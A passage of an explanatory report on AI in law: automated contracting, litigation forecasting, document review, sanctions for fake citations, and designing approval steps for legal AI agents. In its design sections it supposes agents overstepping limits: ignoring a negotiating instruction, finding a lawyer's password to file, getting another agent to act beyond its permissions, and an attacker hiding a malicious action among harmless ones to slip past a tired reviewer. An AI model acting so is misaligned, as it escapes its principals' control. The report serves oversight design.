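Measuring accuracy is difficult even for a company with good records. Most lawsuits settle, so nobody learns what the court would have awarded. The estimate can also influence the result. If a tool estimates €4 million and the company authorises its lawyers to pay up to that amount, the case may settle for about €4 million and make the tool look accurate, even if the claimant would have taken €2.5 million. A fairer test would have the tool make estimates for closed cases it hasn't seen, using only the documents that existed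 when the company's lawyers made their own estimates, and compare the two sets.

Predictions of legal fees are easier to test because the company receives an invoice whether it wins, loses or settles. If an AI tool predicts €600,000 in fees, the company can find out within a few years whether it was right. But companies shouldn't automatically add that figure to the provision. Under American rules, a company chooses whether to record expected legal fees in advance or as it incurs them, and it must apply its choice consistently. A person who knows the company's policy should check what the tool has included.

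For now, these tools are better suited to sorting claims and finding overlooked documents than to deciding what goes in the accounts. A company can build a strong case for relying on its model's total if it has thousands of similar claims and years of results to test the model on, but a company with one €10 million lawsuit has no comparable record.

### When software makes a contract

A contract clause can bind a company without anyone reading it. The main US rule is section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 of the 50 states have adopted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. Under the version in the Minnesota Legislature's *Automated Transactions*, the parties' electronic agents may form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. An agent can also form a contract with a person. Proskauer's *Contract Law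 in the Age of Agentic AI* explains that New York, the exception, has its own statute on electronic records and that a federal law also supports electronic contracts there.

Under Section 14, a company cannot avoid a contract merely because no person reviewed it. Ordinary contract law still governs what the terms mean and whether fraud or a mistake makes them unenforceable.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on automated contracting in July 2024, but it has no force until a country enacts it. The text (UNCITRAL, 2025) attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. No one can avoid responsibility just because the result was unexpected. The law expressly covers systems whose output isn't fully predictable, so it fits language models.

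The model law has a safeguard for surprising actions, but it protects companies much better from absurd terms than from ordinary bad ones. The other party can't rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Suppose the supplier's agent offers the hotel ovens for $50 each when they normally cost $5,000. The hotel should realise something has gone wrong, so it probably couldn't insist on the price. But if the agent accepts liability for the hotel's lost profits, the hotel has no reason to suspect a mistake, because suppliers sometimes agree to that.

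The best-known court decision on contracts between programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). B2C2 used an algorithm to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. A fault in Quoine's software led to trades at about 250 times the normal rate, which gave B2C2 a large profit. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. The court held that Quoine had broken its contract by reversing them, according to RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* (2021).

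Quoine argued that the trades rested on a mistake that B2C2 had exploited. According to Asia Law Network's summary, the majority thought the mistake was about how the platform worked, not about a term of the contracts. The majority also assessed the programmer's knowledge, because the algorithm couldn't know anything. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* explains that the relevant period for this knowledge ran from the programming until the contract. B2C2's programmer hadn't set out to exploit such a mistake, so the trades stood. The Singapore Law Review's *Algorithmic contracts* describes a dissent by Judge Mance, who would have allowed a contract to be set aside if a reasonable person aware of the circumstances would have seen an obvious fundamental error.

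UNCITRAL's safeguard is closer to the dissent, since it depends on what the other party should have known. The majority's approach is also harder to apply to a language model. B2C2's algorithm followed fixed rules that a programmer had written with particular prices in mind. With a language model, it's possible that nobody at the supplier or the AI company thought about the hotel's contract before the agent agreed to it. A court might look instead at what the person who instructed the agent knew, but *Quoine* doesn't settle the point. A company therefore shouldn't count on a court to undo what its agent has signed.

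### Approved edits and free negotiation

Suppose the hotel wants to buy 40 more ovens for $200,000 and sends back the supplier's standard contract with changes. The supplier could give an AI agent a list of acceptable edits, such as payment within 45 days instead of 30. Or it could tell the agent to negotiate the terms at its own discretion and close the sale by Friday.

If the agent works from a list, a lawyer and a sales manager have approved each edit before the agent sees the contract. The agent only has to recognise the edit, and the supplier can test this on old contracts. But the agent could mistake a similar edit for an approved one. For example, the hotel might write "45 days after the ovens have operated without fault", which could delay payment for months. The agent should therefore accept an edit only if the wording matches exactly, and otherwise stop and ask a person.

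Edits that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. The supplier might accept either later payment or delivery before any deposit, but accepting both would mean lending the hotel $200,000 for 45 days. Ten negotiable clauses with three approved versions of each allow 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible contracts, and nobody will have read most of them. The list should name the combinations that need approval, and a total limit on price and credit would catch some that the list misses.

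An agent that negotiates freely can make trades that a list doesn't allow. It might give up the exclusion of lost profits for a 2% higher price, which earns the supplier $4,000. That could be a good bargain if the hotel rarely hosts events, but the hotel claimed $9,000 for a single lost banquet in the earlier dispute, and a week without a kitchen in high season could cost far more. The agent would need to know how much risk the supplier can bear, and the supplier may never have written that down. The supplier can still benefit by letting the agent propose trades and having a person approve the final contract.

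If the agent ignores an instruction never to accept liability for lost profits, the supplier may still be bound if the hotel didn't know about that instruction. The two companies could agree in advance that no change takes effect until a named person at each company confirms it. This is probably the simplest protection for a supplier with a few regular customers. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* describes a joint project with UNCITRAL to write standard terms for such arrangements. The supplier should also not give any agent that negotiates freely the right to sign.

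### Clauses to keep for people

Companies draw up their own policies on who may approve which clauses. They commonly have lawyers or senior managers approve clauses that could create a very large loss, give away something valuable, or restrict the business for years. For the oven contract, a sensible division might look like this:

| Clause | The agent may accept | A person decides |
|---|---|---|
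| Payment | 30 or 45 days after delivery | Longer credit or instalments |
| Delivery | Any date the factory has confirmed | Penalties for late delivery |
| Liability | The supplier's standard limit | A higher limit, or liability for lost profits |
| Indemnity (a promise to cover the other side's losses) | The standard wording | Any change |
| Confidentiality | A term of two to five years | Permission to share customer data |
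| Exclusivity | Nothing | Any promise not to sell to other hotels |
| Disputes | The supplier's home courts | Foreign courts or arbitration |

The company could relax these limits for very small sales. If it sells a $60 thermometer, a lawyer's $50 review would use up most of the price. Even then, the agent shouldn't accept an unlimited indemnity, because the possible loss doesn't depend on the price.

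The finance officer's list should also include price, because a bad contract can itself create a provision. Suppose the agent agrees to sell 100 ovens for €4,000 each when they cost €4,500 to make and deliver. The company will lose €50,000 if it fulfills the contract, or €20,000 if it pays a fee to cancel. Under IAS 37, such a contract is onerous and the company must record the smaller loss, so the agent has added €20,000 to its liabilities before anyone has sued. American rules generally don't allow a company to record such a loss in advance unless a specific rule provides for it, so an American finance officer might not notice the contract until the ovens ship.

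## Who should approve litigation strategy, disclosure and court filings?

If the burned cook sues the supplier, the supplier's lawyer has to choose a defence, search the company's emails for relevant documents and file papers with the court. An AI tool can help with each task, but each needs a different approval rule. The lawyer should make the strategic choices, because AI forecasts are least reliable in the uncertain cases where the client most needs advice. For document searches, courts have for more than a decade let lawyers use software to exclude documents that nobody has read, provided a sample suggests that the software misses few relevant ones. Even a small error rate is unacceptable in court papers, because one invented case can lead to a fine.

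### How well can software predict a lawsuit?

Litigation strategy covers whether to sue, in which court, on which arguments and when to stop. Each choice depends partly on the likely outcome, which prediction tools estimate by comparing the dispute with past ones.

*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for predicting case outcomes, built from 102,721 American civil cases. A language model read each filing and answered a fixed set of questions about it, such as who the parties were and what they wanted. The software then found the earlier cases with the most similar records and calculated how often the plaintiff had won. A statistical model combined this win rate with the area of law, the stage of the case and the past results of the judge and law firms to estimate the probabilities of the plaintiff winning, losing and settling.

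Of the three possible outcomes, the one the tool rated most likely was correct for 61% of the filings tested. Always guessing "settlement" would have been correct for 45%. A simpler version that used basic facts such as the court and the types of party, but not the text of the documents, reached 58%, so reading and comparing documents added only three percentage points on average.

A small group of cases was much more predictable than the average. When the model gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was right 95% to 97% of the time, but only about one filing in twenty got a probability that high. In the middle of the range, it was right about half the time. Cases with companies as parties, such as a supplier's suit against a hotel company, were the hardest to predict. Forecasts also didn't become more certain as a case went on, after adjusting for its length, so running the tool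 again every month would probably not help the supplier decide when to stop litigating.

The model has two other limits for anyone planning a case. It predicts who will win but not how much, and the difference between $5,000 and $40,000 would matter a great deal to the supplier. The researchers also had to count a settlement as a loss for the plaintiff if the court's record showed only a dismissal, so plaintiffs may have received large sums in some of the cases counted as losses.

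Many earlier accuracy claims deserve even more caution. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) cites a review which found that only 12 of 171 papers claiming to predict court decisions did so. In many of the others, the software read the judgment itself, which contains the outcome.

*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such clues help. On 33,158 claims from British employment tribunals, the best model scored 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to wins, losses and other outcomes. A model that could see only 200 telltale phrases, such as "claimant failed to", scored 0.56. But when the researchers removed those phrases before training, the score barely fell, so the software had learned something besides the phrases.

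The best model also beat law PhD students specialising in employment law, who scored about 0.51. Both worked from summaries of roughly 80 words per case, written after the judgment. A lawyer who could question the client and read the file might do much better.

A firm buying a prediction tool should ask how much more accurate it is than a simple guess on the firm's own kind of case. According to *The Judge Variable* (2025), someone who always predicts that the party appealing to the US Supreme Court will win is right nearly 68% of the time, because the court mostly takes cases it may reverse. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) reports a model that got 82% of cases right in the term that began in October 2024. That is a real improvement of about 14 points over the simple guess, though smaller than the 32-point gain over a coin toss.

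### When a forecast makes the decision

The State Bar of California says competence requires that the lawyer "retains control over strategic decision-making". It warns that AI agents can shape strategy without being asked to when they sequence the steps of a case and prioritise its issues. Keeping control in practice, rather than just on paper, takes more work than signing the advice.

Suppose the hotel offers $16,000 to settle the supplier's $40,000 claim, and a trial would cost the supplier another $12,000 that it couldn't recover. Leaving the counterclaim aside, the supplier does better on average by refusing if

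chance of winning × $40,000 − $12,000 > $16,000

which means a chance above 70%. If the tool reports 75%, the lawyer advises refusing, and if it reports 65%, the lawyer advises accepting. The lawyer gives the advice either way, but unless they have their own reason to prefer one figure, the tool has made the decision. An offer of $4,000 is different. The supplier should refuse it if the chance is above 40%, so it doesn't matter which forecast is right.

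The lawyer should therefore work out the break-even chance, and write down their own estimate with reasons, before opening the tool. If the lawyer's estimate and the tool's fall on opposite sides of the break-even chance, the lawyer can look at the past cases behind the forecast and may find that none involved a promise like the one the supplier's sales manager made about the banquet. Writing the estimate first also guards against automation bias, because the lawyer has already committed to a view.

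Ignoring the tool would also be a mistake. Lera and colleagues cite research finding that lawyers often judged their own cases poorly and that parties who rejected settlement offers frequently did worse at trial. A forecast of a 30% chance of success may correct a lawyer's overconfidence.

A lawyer can't evaluate an argument that the tool left out, so arguments need a different check from forecasts. An agent that drafts a claim for breach of contract may have rejected a claim for misrepresentation or never generated one. The lawyer should list the possible claims before the agent starts, or at least ask which ones it rejected and why. The choice of court also needs a legal reason. In the study by Lera and colleagues, state court cases were more predictable than federal ones, probably because many are routine, but moving a difficult case to a state court wouldn't make it routine.

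The client should see the forecast of a case's result as well as the lawyer, because the client is entitled to decide whether to settle and the lawyer may not pass the forecast on. Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2018), in *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, gave parties in Mexico's largest labour court personalised predictions of their results. Settlement rates doubled, but only when the worker was present to receive the prediction. VoxDev suggests this is because a lawyer with many cases can gamble on a big win in one of them, whereas the worker has only one case.

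Prior approval of litigation strategy should cover the decision and the reasons for it. The usual division between client and lawyer still applies. An agent can prepare the options, but it shouldn't have authority to withdraw a claim, since a court might not let the supplier bring it again.

### How courts came to trust software with documents

In discovery, which English lawyers call disclosure, each side usually has to search its files and hand over relevant documents. In **technology-assisted review**, lawyers mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software trained on those choices ranks the rest. Lawyers then read the highest-ranked documents and leave most of the lowest-ranked ones unread.

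An American court first approved computer-assisted document review in 2012, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a sex discrimination case with about three million emails. The parties accepted the method in principle but argued about the details. Judge Andrew Peck allowed it under a protocol that included several rounds of training and a final random sample of the discarded documents. The defendant also agreed to show the plaintiffs the non-privileged documents it used for training.

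In 2015, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, Judge Peck wrote that it was "black letter law" that courts would let a party use software to review documents if it wanted to. He also objected to holding the software to a higher standard than keyword searches or human reviewers. The English High Court approved its use in 2016 in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property*, where more than three million documents remained after duplicates were removed. Both sides had agreed to use the software, and the judge saw no evidence that it was less accurate than people. Later that year, in *Brown v BCA Trading*, the High Court allowed it over one party's objection.

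Human review performed poorly in a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron. Lawyers and paralegals believed that their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents in a case, but the searches had found about 20%.

### The statistical check

Suppose several people sue the manufacturer of the ovens, and it has 320,000 emails to search. The software puts forward 20,000, and lawyers confirm that 10,800 of these are relevant. It discards the other 300,000. To estimate what it missed, lawyers read a random sample of 1,500 discarded emails and find 6 relevant ones. If the rest of the pile is similar, the software missed

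6 ÷ 1,500 × 300,000 = 1,200 relevant emails

The share of all relevant documents that a search finds is its **recall**:

10,800 ÷ (10,800 + 1,200) = 90%

The lawyers have read 21,500 emails, plus those they used for training, instead of 320,000. At 50 emails an hour, reading the 21,500 takes 430 hours, while reading all 320,000 would take 6,400.

The 90% estimate is uncertain because another random sample might have contained 3 relevant emails or 10. The table gives the range at the usual 95% confidence level and shows what would happen if the lawyers read four times as many emails and found relevant ones at the same rate.

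| Emails sampled | Relevant emails in the sample | Relevant emails missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 6 | About 440 to 2,600 | 81% to 96% |
| 6,000 | 24 | About 770 to 1,790 | 86% to 93% |

The manufacturer can't honestly promise 90% recall based on the smaller sample, but it can say that recall was probably above 80%. The larger sample halves the width of the range but takes another 90 hours.

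The calculation assumes that the lawyers recognise every relevant email in the sample. If they overlook 2 out of 8, the corrected estimate is 1,600 missed emails and a recall of 87%. The low share of relevant emails in the discarded pile can also mislead. Six in 1,500 is only 0.4%, but if the search had found 1,800 relevant emails instead of 10,800, the same 0.4% would mean a recall of 60%.

Sampling also treats every document as equally important. If the software discarded the one email that proves the manufacturer knew about the faulty door, the sample of 1,500 has a 0.5% chance of including it.

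### Does the precedent cover generative AI?

Courts had several reasons to accept that documents could be discarded unread. The rules require a reasonable search, not a perfect one, and having people review every document was slow, expensive and often worse. Relevance is a yes-or-no question, so lawyers could measure the results without understanding the software. The other side could see and challenge the protocol, and ask for more documents if something was obviously missing. Someone also remained responsible, since in US federal courts a lawyer signs discovery responses to certify that they made a reasonable inquiry.

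Those reasons apply almost unchanged when a language model sorts emails into relevant and irrelevant. The sample can test the discarded emails whether the software learned from marked examples or followed a written instruction. But a firm has to test again if it changes the model or the instruction during the review. The manufacturer might resist showing the other side an instruction that reveals what its lawyers think is important, but it could share the sample results instead.

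Privileged documents need tighter control. Missing 10% of the relevant emails may be acceptable, but handing over one email containing a lawyer's advice can damage the case, even if a US federal court orders that the disclosure doesn't waive privilege. An agent can flag emails that might be privileged, but a lawyer should approve the final set before it leaves the firm.

The precedent doesn't extend to legal writing. Lawyers can check discarded emails by sampling because the court tolerates some misses, but no court tolerates invented cases in a brief, even if 90% of its citations are genuine. A summary of 1,000 emails also has no single right answer against which to count errors.

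### What a lawyer certifies by filing

Model Rule 3.1 forbids lawyers to bring or defend a claim without a non-frivolous basis in law and fact. Rule 3.3 forbids them to knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court, and requires them to correct any they have already made. A lawyer who cites an invented case in a filing, believing it to be real, may not have knowingly made a false statement, but they break the duty to correct it if they learn the truth and keep quiet.

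Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which applies in US federal trial courts, a lawyer who signs or files a paper certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and its factual claims have supporting evidence or are likely to get it. Trusting an AI tool is no defence if a reasonable lawyer would have checked its output.

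Under the federal rules, a filing made through a lawyer's electronic filing account, with the lawyer's authorisation and name in the signature block, counts as the lawyer's signature. A lawyer who tells an AI agent to file whatever it finishes by midnight may therefore have signed a document they have never seen. If an agent finds the lawyer's password and files without permission, the signature is probably invalid, but the lawyer would still have to explain to the judge how the agent got the password.

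California's bar tells lawyers not to let AI agents file on their own. Rule 11 doesn't mention AI but has nearly the same effect, because it requires a reasonable inquiry into each paper filed, and a lawyer who hasn't read a paper can hardly have made one.

### From Mata to the sanctions of 2026

The first famous case was *Mata v. Avianca*. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports that Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two New York lawyers in 2023 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. The penalty was $5,000. The lawyers had stood by the cases after the judge questioned them. Vaquill, a legal data company, notes that the judge found bad faith because of their "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements to the court.

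England's leading decision is *Ayinde*, in which the High Court considered two matters together in June 2025. In one, a barrister had cited five cases that didn't exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on the client's research, and 18 of the 45 authorities were invented. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators. CMS's *Artificial intelligence in litigation practice post Ayinde and Mazur* explains that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, even if a trainee or someone else did it, and that a solicitor can't leave accuracy to the client. The heads of firms and barristers' chambers must also take practical steps to make sure their people comply. Sanctions range from public criticism to contempt of court and, in extreme cases, referral to the police.

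| Case | Court and date | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | Federal trial court, New York, June 2023 | $5,000 |
| *Ayinde* | High Court, London, June 2025 | Referral to regulators |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* | Federal trial court, Oregon, December 2025 and March 2026 | $110,204 and dismissal of the claims |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* | Fifth Circuit, February 2026 | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* | Ninth Circuit, June 2026 | $2,500 per lawyer, plus six months' suspension from that court |
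| *Leiske v. Kidd* | Delaware Court of Chancery, November 2026 | $2,500 |

*Couvrette*, a family dispute over a winery, led to the largest sum against lawyers in the American cases that Vaquill counted. According to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), three briefs filed over five months contained 15 fake cases and eight fabricated quotations, and one of the clients may have helped to generate them. Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* lists a $15,500 fine and $94,704 for the other side's legal fees. The lawyers had deleted the fake cases but left the statements of law that relied on them, which the judge called a cover-up. The next largest reported penalty of early 2026 was $30,000, from the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave*.

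The size of a sanction depends heavily on what the lawyer does after someone notices the error. The judges in both *Fletcher* and *Lnu* wrote that more candour might have led to a lighter sanction. The amount can also reflect reporting thresholds. Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* reports a Los Angeles penalty one cent below the amount that must be reported to the State Bar.

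Clients can suffer greater losses than their lawyers. The plaintiffs in *Couvrette* can't bring their claims again. A federal judge in New York ended another lawsuit because of a lawyer's false citations and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opponents who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

The November case is the most troubling for firms that rely on policies. Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the sanctioned Delaware lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and that the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. He cited real cases but included fake quotations from them. When someone pointed this out, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place.

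Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a public database of these decisions. It held 2,334 cases worldwide on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The count includes people representing themselves, who accounted for 885 of the 1,492 American entries when Vaquill analysed them in October. Another 587 involved lawyers, and only 116 of those recorded a professional sanction. Where the entry gave a sum of money, the median was $3,000.

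### New York's rule and the English proposals

New York chose not to create a special duty for AI. Part 161 of its court rules, which took effect on 1 June 2026, allows lawyers and parties to use AI in court papers and states that they should not have to disclose it. The New York Unified Court System told lawyers that they must check AI-assisted papers independently. Bad Faith's *What New York actually decided about AI in legal practice* points out that the duty to check comes from the model rule that judges may adopt, and that it mostly restates what a signature already certifies.

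Part 161 also lets judges write their own rules, and some ask lawyers to identify which paragraphs of a brief AI drafted, so a New York lawyer has to read the judge's rules as well as the state's. A state bill to make disclosure compulsory has not advanced since January 2025. The court system has the better argument if the aim is accuracy, because disclosure shows that the lawyer used AI but not whether they checked the result. Disclosure could still help a judge decide which papers to examine more closely.

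In England, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, set up a working group on AI in court documents. The group's interim proposals of early 2026 would require no new declaration for pleadings and written arguments if a named lawyer takes professional responsibility for them. Trial witness statements would need a declaration that nobody had used AI to generate their content, and experts would have to explain how they had used AI.

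Treating evidence more strictly than argument makes sense because a judge can look up a cited case but not what a witness would have said without the software. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), citing the Guardian, describes a police officer who gave Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked for the most "tear-jerking" statement possible. The Court of Appeal condemned the practice, which checking citations would not have caught.

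Supervision can also fail at the last step. CMS describes a Birmingham case in which a firm filed a witness statement with fictitious authorities, generated by an AI feature in its case management software. The firm had failed to check the output and control its documents, so the false draft reached the court with a signed statement that it was true. The judge didn't object to the AI feature, but the firm had to pay wasted costs.

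### Have verification duties reduced false citations?

The early record is discouraging. Rule 11 applied to the lawyers in *Mata* and has applied to every federal lawyer since, yet Vaquill counted 4 American entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The Fifth Circuit (2026) wrote in *Fletcher* that the problem "shows no sign of abating". Use of AI also grew, so we can't tell from these figures whether lawyers became less careful. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings had no errors or had errors that went unnoticed.

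The worldwide numbers have recently started to fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. The fourth-quarter figure exaggerates the decline because the quarter was little more than half over. The database also grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, so it was still adding decisions from earlier quarters. The 19% fall from the first quarter to the third is more credible, though later additions may shrink it.

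Charlotin gives most of the credit to better AI tools, which fits benchmarks showing that the best systems now rarely invent sources. The new duties arrived too late to explain much, since Part 161 took effect in June and a judge may not rule on a bad citation until months after the lawyer files it. Fear of sanctions may have contributed. But checking 15 authorities for ten minutes each takes $750 of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour, so a $3,000 penalty would outweigh that only if the chance of receiving it were above 25%. Suspension and public embarrassment are probably stronger deterrents than the money.

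England shows little sign of improvement. Bot Mutiny reports that journalists found at least 25 cases in 2026 judgments with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a barrister's list of suspected and confirmed British cases reached 100 in October. One recent incident involved a senior Crown prosecutor. A Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) traces the invented case to an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. A duty that applies only when a lawyer chooses to use AI might not cover this, so California's requirement to verify every citation, whatever its source, is safer.

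A better test of the duties would compare similar courts with and without them. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for its whole region and rejected it, while the Ninth Circuit imposed certification for two years on the firm in *Lnu*. If courts that require certification received fewer fake citations per thousand briefs than similar courts that don't, that would be good evidence that signing changes lawyers' behaviour.

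Even then, the result would mainly concern citations that don't exist, which software can increasingly catch. The Free Law Project, where Hicks works, builds free tools that check AI output against real court records. A lawyer still has to open a genuine case to check that it supports the sentence that cites it. The lawyer in *Leiske* didn't do this even after learning that the quotations were false.

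## How is an approval step designed so that it works?

The Delaware law firm in *Leiske* had an AI policy, but one of its lawyers still misdescribed real cases to a court. A general instruction to review AI output is not enough. A firm also has to decide which actions must wait for approval, who approves them, and what that person sees before deciding.

### From a list of acts to a record

The design starts with a list of everything the system could do. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) says that a provider's most basic compliance task is a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. The paper addresses companies that put agents on the EU market, but a law firm needs the same inventory, and it should cover what the software can do as well as what the firm wants it to do. If the supplier's lawyer connects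 an agent to the office email so that it can read the hotel's replies, the connection may also let it send, forward and delete messages.

The firm then grades each act by how much harm an error could do, whether anyone could undo it, and who has the right to decide. Filevine, writing in the National Law Review, uses traffic-light colours. Agents may do green tasks, such as basic scheduling, on their own. A lawyer checks yellow tasks, such as a draft demand letter. Agents may not do red tasks, such as final settlement negotiations, on their own. The colours are easy to remember, but a dangerous task can end up in a harmless category. Entering the deadline for suing looks like scheduling, yet a wrong date could make the supplier lose its whole claim. The firm would notice this risk if it graded stakes and reversibility separately.

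Next, the firm removes every permission the work doesn't need. Akerman (2025) argues against this because restrictions would undermine the technology's potential, and would instead give legal agents "free range" under the ten commandments reprinted in Alabama's opinion. The argument has some merit for permission to read, because an agent that sees only part of the file will give worse advice. It is weak for permission to send and file, because nothing else would stop an agent that ignored a commandment. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose that the surrounding software enforce the limits, so that they don't depend on an agent's self-restraint.

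Removing a permission from one agent may not be enough if a firm runs several. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent that lacks a permission and asks another agent to act for it. A drafting agent that can't send email could pass its letter to a scheduling agent that can. The report recommends checking authority again at every sensitive act and giving each agent its own login instead of a person's.

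A firm can choose a check for each action an AI tool might take. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that blocks forbidden actions, allows listed low-risk ones and sends everything else to a person. This way, a person sees any action the firm forgot to list.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an escalation rule under which an agent stops if its chance of success falls below a threshold, if the act is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a limit. The first condition is the least dependable because language models frequently misstate their confidence, as Reid and colleagues note. Software can check a sum, a recipient or a type of document without relying on the model's confidence.

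For the supplier's dispute with the hotel, the result might look like this:

| Act | Likely harm from an error | Can anyone undo it? | Who decides | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft | Wasted time | Yes | The lawyer | None until someone uses it |
| Send a payment reminder | Wrong sum or interest rate | Usually, with a correction | The lawyer, who approves the template | Later review of a sample, and escalation if the hotel disputes the debt |
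| Enter the deadline for suing | Loss of the claim | Only until the deadline passes | The lawyer | Prior approval |
| Send a counter-offer | An offer that is too low, or a leaked fact | Rarely, once the hotel accepts | The supplier for the amount, the lawyer for the text | Prior approval |
| Accept a settlement | Loss of money or of other claims | Rarely | The supplier, on the lawyer's advice | Prior approval |
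| File the claim | A false statement to the court | Partly, by amendment | The supplier on whether to sue, the lawyer on the contents | Prior approval |
| Delete documents | Loss of evidence | Perhaps not | Nobody needs this act | Permission removed |

Each approval needs a named person and a deputy, because the named lawyer may be on a plane when the time limit expires. The system should warn both well before then. When an act needs two decisions, approving one doesn't count as approving the other. The supplier may, for example, approve $33,000 without noticing that the agreement also gives up its claim for interest.

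Finally, the firm should keep a record that would let a stranger reconstruct the approval. A name and a time don't show what the lawyer approved, so the record should also include the exact text, the recipient, the attachments, the sources and warnings shown on the screen, and any changes the lawyer made. The approval should cover only the recorded version, and the agent should have to request approval again if it alters a sentence afterwards.

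According to *New AI Guidance for Law Firms*, by the IT company Innovative Computing Systems, Alabama's opinion recommends that a firm document which tool it used on a matter, what task it gave the tool and how the supervising lawyer verified the result. For high-stakes tasks, Filevine also suggests keeping the agent's reasoning log in the client's file. The firm should also keep a plain list of the documents the agent opened and the messages it sent.

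The Alabama State Bar warns that the other side may be able to demand prompts, drafts and interaction logs. Logging review times is therefore a risk, since the log could show a four-second approval. But without a log, a lawyer who spent forty minutes reviewing a settlement would have trouble proving it.

### When prior approval pays

The comparison made earlier between Joe's $50 claim and the supplier's $40,000 one can serve as a rule for any act. A firm should approve the act beforehand if

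p × L × c > r

where p is the chance of a serious error, L is the loss it would cause, c is the chance that the reviewer catches it, and r is the cost of the review.

Suppose a routine letter has a 2% chance of a serious error that would cost $500, and a reviewer catches 60% of errors. Reading the letter takes three minutes of a $300-an-hour lawyer's time, or $15.

0.02 × $500 × 0.60 = $6

The review costs more than it saves, and better reviewing wouldn't change that, because even a perfect reviewer would save only $10. The loss would have to exceed $1,250 to justify having a lawyer read every letter.

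Another example is accepting a settlement in a larger dispute, with a 3% chance of a serious error and a possible loss of $80,000. The same reviewer spends forty minutes on it, at a cost of $200.

0.03 × $80,000 × 0.60 = $1,440

Approval is worth about seven times what it costs. It would still be worth the cost if the reviewer caught only one error in twelve, so the firm can decide without a precise estimate of c, the share of errors the reviewer catches.

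By the calculation for the letter, review costs more than it saves. If the firm sends 1,000 letters a month and a lawyer reads 100 of them, the review costs $1,500 and catches about 1.2 errors, saving $600. The reason to sample is to learn whether the error rate is still 2%, so that the firm can stop the letters if it isn't.

### Where the sum misleads

Legal duties override the rule, so it is useful only for acts that the law leaves to the firm's judgment. California's guidance requires a lawyer to approve every court document regardless of the rule's result, and a client has the right to decide on a settlement of any size.

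The catch rate also falls as the number of approvals rises. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes until tiring after a set number of requests, which was 50 in one version. In that version, 39% of the dangerous actions got through when the software referred all 125 proposed actions to the reviewer, and 22% got through when it referred only 72% of the proposed actions. These percentages are of little use to a law firm, because Turan assumed how fast people tire and deliberately chose difficult actions. But the simulation shows that the cost of reviewing a letter includes its effect on the lawyer's review of whatever comes next. If reviewing letters all morning lowers the catch rate on the $80,000 settlement from 60% to 50%, the expected loss rises by $240, which is more than the settlement review costs.

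An opponent could exploit this. Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. The attack succeeded 40% of the time when the software referred most routine actions to the reviewer, and never when it referred about a quarter of them. The hotel's lawyer could try something similar by returning the contract with one important edit among fifty trivial ones.

The loss is often the hardest number to estimate. An admission that two ovens were faulty might have no effect or might decide the case, and no sensible figure exists for the loss of a tenant's home. An error that could cost $500 in one letter could cost $500,000 if a template repeats it in 1,000 letters, so the lawyer should approve the template and the first batch, even though reading each later letter isn't worthwhile.

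Errors can also build on one another when later acts rely on earlier ones that nobody checked. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this in a formula for the cheapest share of acts to leave unreviewed:

a* = (r − h) ÷ 2βh

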